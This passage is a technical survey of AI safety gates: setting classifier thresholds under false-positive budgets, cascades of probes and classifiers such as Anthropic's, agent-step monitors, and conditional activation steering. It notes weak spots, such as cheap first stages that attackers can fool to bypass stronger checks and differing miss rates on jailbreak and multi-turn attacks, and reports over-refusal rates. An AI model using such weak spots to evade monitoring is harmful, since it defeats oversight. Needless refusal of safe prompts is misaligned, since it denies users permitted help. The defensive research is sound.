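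A simple model shows what to expect from less contrived scores. Let the benign scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and let the harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by d standard deviations. If τ lies t standard deviations above the benign average, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t),

detection rate = Φ(d − t),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. A false positive rate of 1% requires t = 2.33 as well, which places τ exactly in the middle of the harmful scores, so the gate catches 50% of them. At 0.1%, t is 3.09 and the gate catches 22%.

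| AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores don't follow the bell-curve model exactly, so AUROC can mislead even about which of two scorers is better. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag activations that look unusual. One of their methods had nearly the same AUROC on two protected models, 0.914 on Ministral 8B and 0.915 on Qwen3 8B. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 67.5% of unsafe cases on Ministral and 42.9% on Qwen3, while the bell-curve model predicts about 62% for both. On Ministral, an older method with an AUROC of 0.829 detected 69.4%, slightly more than their method did.

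Privacy researchers have made the same objection to AUROC. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One simple attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test but identified no training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues object that AUROC averages over every false positive rate, including rates above 50%, at which no one would use the result. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low false positive rates. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the same measure for jailbreak detectors, separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide a family that the detector almost always misses.

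### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

Letting a guard model reason before it gives a verdict often improves its overall accuracy but makes its score less useful when false positives must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 guard for safety classification and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with false positives held to 1%, it reduced the share of unsafe text detected from 40.0% to 13.8%.

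To find out why, the researchers interrupted guards at each step of their reasoning and measured the probability they gave to "unsafe". For one harmless input, it rose from 9% to 99%. The probability also rose on average across the guards' false positives. A reasoning guard tends to become nearly certain whether or not it is right, so its false positives end up among the highest scores. To exclude them, the operator has to raise the threshold τ so far that most of the harmful cases fall below it too.

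Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an extreme case in a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images that wrote about 238 tokens before each verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score in one pass without reasoning, which takes 68 milliseconds instead of about 10 seconds. Its scores are spread out and close to the true frequencies of harm.

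Well-spread scores give an operator many thresholds to choose from, but they don't guarantee a good one. When Na ran ResponseGuard on answers one sentence at a time with τ at 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of benign ones. Na studied one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. The broader pattern has more support, since Chegini and colleagues saw it in several model families and in a second task, spotting answers that their source material doesn't support. They also found exceptions, including one set of Covid questions where reasoning raised detection at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model made so few false positives there to begin with.

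Asking a model to state its confidence as a number creates a similar difficulty. Chegini and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with the probabilities it gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe". When the model answered without reasoning, the probabilities detected 30.6% of unsafe text at 1% false positives, while the stated ratings detected 10.0%, and none at all on five of nine test sets. Both scores ranked examples in much the same order, but the stated ratings bunched at a few round numbers, and a threshold can only be set between the bunches.

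Bista and colleagues found wide gaps between operating points when they asked models for the probability that an email was phishing. Across 39,935 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10. The table shows each model's two neighbouring operating points on either side of a 1% target.

| Model | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% detected, 4.0% false positives | 87.5% detected, 0.8% false positives |
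| GPT-4o | 88.7% detected, 1.5% false positives | 56.4% detected, 0.1% false positives |

An operator can't set the GPT-4o filter to exactly 1% false positives, because groups of emails share the same score. The only way to split such a group is to choose among its emails at random, and then the same email may pass one day and not the next. Averaging several runs of the model works better. Single runs with some randomness in the output gave 33 different scores and detected 28.5% of phishing and spam at 0.5% false positives. The average of three runs gave 105 different scores and detected 73.2% at almost the same false positive rate, but tripled the cost.

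### How many benign examples a strict budget needs

A threshold that meets the false positive budget on a calibration sample may exceed it on live traffic. Tong and colleagues simulated the plain quantile rule in a thousand runs, each with about 500 benign examples and a budget of 5%. The true false positive rate exceeded the budget in about half the runs, because a sample quantile is about as likely to land too low as too high. Cross-validation, which repeats the estimate on different parts of the data, did no better.

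Their remedy is to aim below the budget by a calculated margin. If the operator sets τ so that m of the n benign examples score above it, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most

Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. The operator picks the largest m that keeps this probability below, say, 5%. With 10,000 benign examples and a budget of 0.1%, the plain quantile rule would let 10 of them score above τ. The corrected rule allows 4. With 100,000 examples it allows 83 instead of 100, so a larger sample buys back most of the lost detection.

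The strictest choice is m = 0, which puts τ at the highest benign score in the set. The sum then reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. If that is still above 5%, no threshold taken from the set can meet the 5% limit. Every budget therefore has a minimum sample size, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also notes.

| False positive budget | Fewest benign examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
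| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

Dividing 3 by the budget gives a quick approximation. The same arithmetic applies when testing a finished gate on fresh examples. If the gate makes no false positives on 3,000 benign requests, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. With no false positives on 300 requests, the developer can claim only a rate below 1%, which still allows almost 10,000 wrong stops a day at a million requests a day.

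*ConformalGuard* uses a related method, conformal calibration. For each new email x, it counts the legitimate calibration emails that score at least as high and computes

p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

The value p(x) ranks an email's score against the calibration emails and is not the probability of harm. The filter acts if p(x) is at most α. With the 2,000 calibration emails that Bista and colleagues used and α set to 1%, it acts on an email only if no more than 19 of them score at least as high. On their test set, this kept the false positive rate below 1% for all three models they tried, while each ordinary method exceeded 1% for at least one model. Since p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a filter with α set to 0.1% and fewer than 999 calibration emails never acts. The guarantee is also weaker than that of Tong and colleagues, because it limits the false positive rate only on average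 over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set can still put a particular filter's rate above α.

Chen and colleagues give a more general bound. If an operator sets τ by the plain quantile rule on m independent benign examples (m is now the size of the whole set), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false positive rate is no more than

α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

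For 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 2.5 percentage points. That much slack is tolerable with a budget of 5%, but it makes the bound useless with a budget of 0.1%. Reducing the slack to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million examples. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, so the calculation by Tong and colleagues works better for strict budgets.

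All these results assume that the benign examples are a fair sample of live traffic, which they often aren't. If the two distributions differ by ε (in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), Bista and colleagues' limit rises from α to α + ε. A difference of one percentage point, hard to notice in a calibration set, could raise a rate of 0.1% to 1.1%. Labels also have to be nearly perfect. With 3,000 examples and a budget of 0.1%, the three highest scores determine τ, and a harmful request mislabelled as benign is likely to be among them. This raises τ and lets similar requests through.

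Meeting a false-positive budget exactly does not show how much harm gets past the safeguard. Chen and colleagues warn that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the rate of misses, and Bista and colleagues state that their method guarantees nothing about recall. A gate that acted at random on 0.1% of requests would meet a budget of 0.1% and let 99.9% of harmful requests through. To estimate the detection rate, an operator needs harmful examples, and the estimate holds only for attacks like the ones in that sample.

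### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

Every way of setting τ discussed so far picks a point on a fixed ROC curve. When Bista and colleagues applied conformal calibration to Claude's scores, the filter moved from the looser to the stricter of its two thresholds in the table above but got no better at telling phishing from ordinary mail. Someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same threshold by hand.

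Rescaling the scores doesn't change the curve either. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, changes the scores but not their order. On Claude's 11 values, it led to the same decisions as the raw scores. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested recalibration in a gate that decides when a simpler, more interpretable model can take over a prediction. Recalibration cut the average error in the gate's probabilities from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of cases it could hand over by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the gate ranked the cases mattered far more. An operator who uses the price rule still benefits from correct probabilities, because that rule compares p with a fixed number.

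To miss less harm without raising more false positives, the operator needs a scorer that separates harmful from benign requests better. Averaging several runs did this for GPT-4o, and Chegini and colleagues got a similar gain by averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning. On the Covid questions, the average detected 79.2% at 1% false positives, more than either score alone. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a gate that intervenes while a model is writing. The gate's limit on unnecessary interventions holds no matter how poor its estimate of safety is, but a better estimate allows a more aggressive threshold within the same limit.

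In the bell-curve model, a gate with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1% detects 50% of harmful requests. Raising τ until the false positive rate falls to 0.05% cuts detection to 17%. A better scorer, with an AUROC of 0.99, could reach the same 0.05% and still detect 50%. Either change makes false positives twenty times rarer, so readers also need the detection rate to tell whether the gate has a better scorer or only a higher threshold.

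A false-positive budget implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false positive, even if the operator never states one. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the AUROC is 0.95. With a budget of 1%, a request that scores exactly at the threshold τ has odds of about 1 to 670 of being harmful, so that budget is right only if a miss is about as bad as 670 false positives. With a budget of 0.1%, the figure is about 113. An operator who tightens the budget from 1% to 0.1% to please users, without improving the scorer, is treating each miss as about one-sixth as serious as before.

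Any scorer can improve the trade-off between missed harm and false positives only up to a limit. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Carlini and colleagues use to design their attack, the best possible score at every false positive rate is the probability of seeing the input if it is harmful, divided by its probability if it is benign. Nobody can compute this ratio exactly for human language, and even the exact ratio could not separate a student and a poisoner who type the same question about a toxin. To do better, the gate needs more information, such as the model's answer or the rest of the conversation.

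## Cheap checks that call in expensive ones

The scorers that best separate harmful requests from benign ones tend to need a lot of compute, and nearly everything they would read is harmless. A cascade avoids most of that computation by running a scorer that needs little compute on all traffic and a more demanding one only on the cases the first one flags. Anthropic compares this escalation to passing a request up to a manager, whereas its earlier system might have refused the request at that point.

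A false alarm does little harm when the first stage only passes the request to a second stage. The operator runs one more computation and the user may wait a little longer, but the answer still arrives if the second stage clears the request. The first stage can therefore flag one benign request in ten, while a single classifier that refuses on its own may be allowed to flag only one in a thousand.

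The false positive rate of the whole cascade is

F = F₁ · F₂,

where F₁ is the share of benign cases that the first stage escalates and F₂ is the share of those escalated benign cases that the second stage blocks. If F₁ is 10%, the second stage can block 1% of the benign cases it receives and the cascade still meets a budget of 0.1%.

Because the second stage sees only escalated requests, it can use a looser threshold and catch more harm. In the bell-curve model, a scorer with an AUROC of 0.99 detects 58% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 83% at 1%. Suppose the first stage escalates 10% of benign requests and 99% of harmful ones, and the two stages make independent errors. With the second stage set to a 1% false positive rate, the cascade detects 99% × 83%, or about 82%, of harmful requests, and its overall false positive rate is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. Real gains are smaller,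 because benign requests that score high in the first stage often score high in the second too. Still, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed their own second stage running on everything. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a first stage with a low threshold remove many would-be false positives and few would-be detections.

### What a cascade costs

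Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two stages per exchange, and e the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that the first stage passes up. Every exchange costs c₁, and a share e of them costs c₂ as well, so the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂.

A cascade runs a cheap check on every request and escalates a fraction e of requests to a more expensive one. Harmful requests are so rare that e depends almost entirely on how often the first check escalates benign requests. If the two checks cost c₁ and c₂ per request, the cascade costs less than running the second check on everything as long as e is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

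The formula fits the first two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first stage was an internal Anthropic model with about a third of the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With c₂ set to 1, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that cost, which matches the share the developers report.

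The cheap classifier therefore accounted for most of the cost. Even if it had escalated nothing, the system would still have cost a third as much as running the second stage on everything. To save much more, the developers needed a cheaper first stage, such as an activation probe, which costs almost nothing.

When c₁ is close to zero, the compute required is about e · c₂. Anthropic's later system uses a probe and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055, which is 7.9 times less than 0.433. Anthropic reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

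The same arithmetic applies to monitoring AI agents. *StepShield* (2026) checks each step an agent takes against fixed text patterns, at no cost, and uses a language model to judge the steps the patterns don't settle, at $0.0003 each. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost by 74.2% compared with using the model on every step. Raising the share of rogue steps from 1% to 20% increased the share sent to the model only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The saving would be just as large if the patterns had judged those steps wrongly, so readers also need a detection rate to interpret it.

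In practice c₂ varies. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prices a language-model monitor by the tokens it reads and writes, at rates that differ about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. If the monitor gives several verdicts and averages them, the operator pays for the written tokens each time. The cost also depends on how often the monitor rereads old messages. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 20 message-lengths. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 20, or 210, unless the operator caches earlier work. If long conversations tend to trigger escalation more often, a 5% escalation rate can add well over 5% of the cost of running the expensive check on everything.

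### Harm that the first stage clears

A cascade of this kind blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it. The detection rate is

D = D₁ · D₂,

where D₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and D₂ is the share of those that the second stage catches. If the first stage escalates 95% and the second catches 90% of what it receives, the cascade detects 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that to 95% and no further, because it never sees the other 5%.

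The two stages may miss some of the same cases. Suppose the first stage clears 5% of harmful exchanges, and the second would catch 90% if it saw them all. The cascade then detects between 85% and 90%, and it reaches 90% if the second stage would also have missed everything harmful that the first clears. A cascade therefore detects more when the misses overlap, because separate misses add up. Overlap is a drawback when either of two scorers can block a request, because the second scorer then adds little.

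These formulas explain why developers set the two thresholds on different data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets the second threshold of its two-stage system on benign traffic, so that the second classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. It sets the first threshold on attacks, low enough to flag the vast majority of examples that Anthropic's own testers had collected. The 10% escalation rate resulted from how many ordinary exchanges scored above that low first threshold, rather than from a target.

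D₁ is hard to measure from live traffic because misses are rare. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and the first stage clears 5 of those 100. An operator who audits a random 1% of cleared exchanges by sending them to the second stage would find about one miss for every 20 million exchanges that the system handles. Collected attacks are far more informative. If the first stage flags all of 299 such attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks drawn from the same source. That bound does not cover new kinds of attack, because the collection includes only attacks that someone has already tried.

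Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weak model to confidently classify a prompt as harmless, the strong model never examines it, so even a slightly worse first stage could help attackers a great deal. They also doubt that a cascade's small advantage over its second stage alone on a fixed test set would hold against people trying to evade the first stage. Anthropic's probe offers some protection because it keeps scoring while the model writes.

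### Anthropic's four systems

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe on that model's activations scores every exchange, and if the score passes the first threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange too. The two raw values are then combined using the weights described earlier, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the probe still counts slightly more. Suppose the probe's raw value is 1, which is mildly suspicious, and the classifier's is −3. The combined value is −0.8, which corresponds to a score of 0.31. If the classifier's value is 3 instead, the combined value is 1.9 and the score is 0.87.

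The developers tried the system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which it scored live traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. A gate that refused whenever the probe fired would have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system.

The table compares this system with the three before it. Computing cost is relative to the oldest.

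| System | Computing cost | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 43 times less compute than the single exchange classifier (rounded to 40 in the paper). Cascading accounts for only part of that reduction. According to the developers, the newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of three without any first stage. The first cascade cut it by a factor of 5.4, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of 1.8. The formula for compute predicts 2.3, so it omits some of the compute the cascade uses.

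The refusal rates in the table don't fall with every new system. The production system refuses 500 queries in a million, up from 360 for the two-stage cascade before it. Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals in exchange for a system that used an eighth as much compute and, in the developers' tests, held up better against attackers. The rates are only loosely comparable, because the four systems guarded different Claude models and each rate comes from that system's first week on live traffic.

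Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That calculation starts from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues published in 2025, not from the 0.073% in the table, which measures something different. For the 0.38%, the researchers took 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and counted how many more refusals occurred with chemical weapons classifiers than without them. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The researchers had also chosen thresholds that allowed up to 0.5% more refusals on WildChat's longer conversations.

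The 0.073% comes from a later build of the same two-classifier design, one that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Its developers set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then measured refusals in production. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about 32%. Much of the apparent improvement since 2025 therefore came before the cascade, and the stricter thresholds probably explain a good part of it.

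### Asking a second model only in the doubtful middle

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can clear an exchange alone but can't block one alone. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe both powers when they tested cascades for detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their rule has two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt goes through;
- if it lies between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides;
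- if it is at or above τ₂, the gate blocks the prompt.

An upper threshold, τ₂, can raise the detection rate because the cascade flags prompts above it without sending them to the language model, which would miss some. Suppose 60% of harmful prompts score above τ₂, 5% score below τ₁ and 35% score between the two. If the language model catches 90% of the middle group, the cascade detects 60% + 31.5%, or 91.5%, of harmful prompts. If the language model had checked all 95% above τ₁ and caught 90% of them, the cascade would have detected 85.5%. In both cases the most it can detect is 95%, because it doesn't flag prompts below τ₁. The disadvantage of the upper threshold is that the cascade also flags benign prompts above τ₂ without a second check, so τ₂ has to be high.

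To find good pairs of thresholds, the researchers started with a hypothetical setup that sends every prompt to the language model, then reassigned prompts to the probe one at a time. The probe can take the lowest-scoring prompts and call them benign, or the highest-scoring ones and call them harmful. Each reassignment saves one call to the language model and may change the total error. Choices at one end don't affect the other, so the procedure always makes the reassignment that adds the least error per call saved. Sometimes the total error falls, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong.

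In principle, an operator could reach any cost between those of two pairs of thresholds by switching between the pairs at random. The researchers consider this a security risk because an attacker could resend a prompt until the random choice let it through. They also show that the pair with the lowest error never needs randomness.

The error measure is a weighted average that counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, and a false positive on a benign security question less than half as much as a miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, scored 2.04%, and the probe scored 2.64%. Combining them gave a lower error than either one alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

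A likely reason is that Flash and the probe do badly on different kinds of prompts. Flash missed 8.74% of attacks wrapped in published jailbreaks, while the probe missed only 2.41%. On attacks that build up over several turns, Flash missed 13.51% and the probe 26.25%. Flash also wrongly flagged 14.09% of short benign security questions, about twice the probe's 6.71%. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the cascade worse, because Flash then overruled the probe on prompts the probe had classified correctly. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

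The evidence for these rankings is weak because the error bars are wide and overlap at most operating points. The probe's error bars reflect luck in training. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, and another 100 might have produced a better or worse one. It is safer to conclude that the cascade does about as well as Flash at a small fraction of the cost than to conclude that it does better.

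The size of that fraction is uncertain too. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the cascade's relative cost should nearly equal the share of prompts it escalates. A cost of a fiftieth would mean escalating 2% of prompts. The paper's main text gives 8% for the best cascade, which would make the cost about a twelfth, and an appendix gives about 3%, which would make it about a thirty-third. The discrepancy may arise because the escalated prompts were short, since the test data also included prompts of more than 900,000 tokens. The saving is large with any of these figures.

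### Spending a fixed budget of expensive calls

Both designs escalate according to the first scorer's own output. A middling score shows that the probe is unsure, but it doesn't show whether a second opinion would help. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, escalate by expected benefit instead. For a case x whose true label is y, they define the value of consulting the expert model as

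v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

the probability that the expert gives to the right label minus the probability that the probe gives to it. The true label is unknown in live use, so they train another probe to predict v from the same activations. A case goes to the expert if its predicted value exceeds a threshold λ.

Two of their cases show how escalating by uncertainty differs from escalating with a value probe. In the first, the safety probe correctly scored an MRI report on an injured wrist as low-stakes, at 0.051, while the expert rated it high-stakes with near certainty. Escalation by uncertainty would have sent the report to the expert and risked replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The safety probe rated this low-stakes with high confidence, so escalation by uncertainty did not send it to the expert. The value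 probe did, and the expert judged it correctly. Confident misses like this limit how well an ordinary cascade can perform. The value probe can recover some of them, but it reads the same activations as the safety probe and may miss the same cases.

The method also keeps the escalation rate within a set limit. For each candidate λ, it counts escalations on a calibration set and calculates how likely so low a count would be if the true rate were above the limit. It accepts λ only if that probability is at most 10%. In 500 random splits of the data with a limit of 30%, the escalation rate exceeded the limit in 3.0% of trials with a strong expert and 4.0% with a weak one. The earlier cascade of McKenzie and colleagues escalated a fixed number of cases from each batch, choosing those nearest the middle of the probe's ranking. The newer method decides case by case, which live traffic requires.

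With a budget of 35% and a strong expert, Gemma-3-27B, the new rule raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over that earlier cascade. With a 1-billion-parameter expert that did worse than the probe on average, the gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points. The system escalated only about 35% of cases to this weak expert, even with a budget of 80%, because further calls would have made the results worse.

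An operator can instead set a minimum accuracy to guarantee, and the method looks for the λ that meets it with the fewest escalations. With a target of 80%, accuracy fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when the researchers simply trusted the accuracy they observed on the calibration data. However, the method found no acceptable λ in a third of trials. When it did find one, it escalated 45.2% of cases on average, compared with 20.8% for the simpler approach.

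These results don't show that the method would work for a gate on live traffic. Half the test cases were high-stakes, the budgets were several times the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to detection when the gate may stop only one benign request in a thousand. The measured gains might depend on those conditions, though the principle of making a call where it will change the verdict does not.

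Other recent cascades keep the simpler uncertainty rule but use different stages. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) puts a small text classifier in front of an 8-billion-parameter guard model and escalates whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising that threshold in steps from 0.5 to 0.99 steadily improved quality and sent more traffic to the large guard. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds the cascade into a single probe. The probe starts with the usual weighted sum of activations. It adds more compute-intensive terms, which multiply activations together, only while the score stays near the middle.

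The second stage can also specialise in the cases it will receive. *D²-Monitor* (2026) uses two probes on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. With one design of second probe, escalating hard cases to it added 0.9 points to F1 (a combination of precision and recall, scored out of 100), and training it on hard cases added 1.0. Doing both added 2.5, more than the two separate gains combined.

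## Steering a model's activations only when a condition is met

The gates described so far refuse a request, stop an answer or hand the work to another model. A gate can instead change the protected model's activations, so that the same model writes a different answer.

### How a steering vector works

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as replies that refuse and replies that comply, and record the list of activations, h, at one layer. The standard vector, which Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also use, is the difference between the two averages:

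v = average for the wanted behaviour − average for the unwanted behaviour.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (2, 5) in refusals and (1, 1) in compliant replies. The refusal vector would be the difference, (1, 4). If the current activations are (1, 2), adding half the vector gives (1.5, 4), which is closer to the refusal average. Later layers compute from the altered numbers, so the model becomes more likely to begin with "Sorry" even though its weights haven't changed.

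With a gate, the update is

h′ = h + g(h) · α · v,

where α is the steering strength and g(h) is the gate. In constant steering, g is always 1. In conditional steering, g is 1 if a risk score computed from the activations crosses τ, and 0 otherwise. Some later methods also allow values in between.

### Why constant steering damages ordinary answers

Fereidouni and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. Many neurons (single entries in the list h) carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, so shifting them only disturbs the model. Others already have values typical of the wanted behaviour, and the vector pushes them away from the values the model normally works with.

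Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, measured the effect of steering on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. They steered it toward refusal at three fixed strengths, then used a risk score to set the strength for each request.

| Steering strength | Successful attacks (SPA-VL) | General ability (MM-Vet) | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 30.5 | 69.5 |
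| 0.25 | 38.1% | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 23.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Set by the risk score | 7.6% | 30.5 | 69.5 |

No fixed steering strength gave both safety and useful answers. At a strength of 0.8, when a user asked whether the cat or the dog in a picture was larger, the model apologised that it could not determine the animals' size.

Steering can make a model less capable as well as cause unwanted refusals. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) added a constant vector meant to make Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 48.7% to 15.8%. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports both problems in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Amplifying one internal feature linked to refusal made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but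 the model also refused more safe ones and did worse on general tests.

### The first gated version

In September 2024, Lee and colleagues introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses a condition vector to determine whether to steer the model and a behaviour vector to steer it.

To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined each of 100 everyday instructions with each of 100 pairs of endings, such as "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which made 10,000 contrasting pairs. The two texts in a pair share an instruction, so they differ only in their endings. Instead of subtracting averages, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the centred activations vary most.

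They built the condition vector c in the same way from whole prompts. A language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and the researchers paired each one with a harmless instruction. The score is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c. In its plain form, this works out to

s(h) = |h · c| / (|h| |c|),

which is near 0 if h is almost perpendicular to c and 1 if the two lie on the same line. In practice, the code also passes the projection through a squashing function.

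A search over layers and thresholds then finds the combination that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, and whether to steer above or below the threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer if the similarity at layer 7 was *below* 0.048.

With that rule, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts, up from 19.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The gate therefore brought the refusal rates of a model with weak safety training close to those of a model with strong training, without changing any weights. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, with few of the borderline questions that usually cause false positives. The search also maximised F1 on equal numbers of harmful and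 harmless prompts instead of capping the false positive rate. A rate of 2.4% is far above the roughly 0.1% that operators allow on live traffic.

An operator can combine conditions, for instance to make a model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything *except* one subject, which suits an assistant meant only for health questions. This restriction worked even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, and it worked better for subjects that differ sharply from the rest. For example, restricting a model to hate speech excluded other requests more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

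*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares CAST with a method that edits weights, notes that CAST's official code checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. This saves computation, but the gate misses harm that first appears in the answer. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) add that a check in an early layer misses harmful content that the model represents only in deeper layers. Their gate for image models runs again at every layer they steer.

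### Varying the strength

An on/off gate applies the same steering strength to every prompt that triggers it, whether borderline or flagrant. *AdaSteer* (2025) instead adjusts the steering strength for each input. It adds one vector along a direction associated with refusal and another along a direction associated with harmfulness, using logistic regression to set the strength of each from the input's position along these directions. Different kinds of jailbreak lie at different points along the refusal direction, so they need different amounts of steering.

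Park and colleagues turn a risk score into a strength. Their method adds a short description of the image and a safety instruction to the request, then lets the model produce three tokens. It measures how closely those tokens resemble the start of a typical refusal and converts that similarity S into

r = σ(a(S − S₀)),

where S₀ is the average similarity on a calibration set of 100 examples, a sets how steeply r rises, and σ is the function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The larger r is, the further the method moves the activations toward refusal.

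The model's behaviour has a threshold even though this formula doesn't include one. In the examples Park and colleagues show, the model generally began refusing unsafe requests at a strength of about 0.4 and safe ones at about 0.6. A request with r = 0.3 therefore gets much the same answer as one with r = 0, and the outcome changes abruptly near r = 0.5. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, refusals rose from 4.0% to 7.2%.

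### Allow, steer or refuse

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds and applies steering in the range between them. The setting is a company whose staff share one model but are allowed to see different information. The gate stops a salesperson from getting an answer meant for the legal department.

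Each department has an anchor, which is the average of the activations from its sample queries. The risk score is the distance between a new query's activations and the anchor for the user's department, summed over several layers.

- Up to τ_safe, the model answers normally.
- Between τ_safe and τ_reject, the gate steers the activations toward the user's anchor and away from those of departments the user may not access.
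- Above τ_reject, the model refuses.

The threshold τ_safe is the 95th percentile of scores for permitted queries, so about 5% of permitted queries get steered or refused. Steering makes that rate easier to accept, because most of those users may still get a usable answer. The threshold τ_reject is the value that gives the highest F1 for detecting violations.

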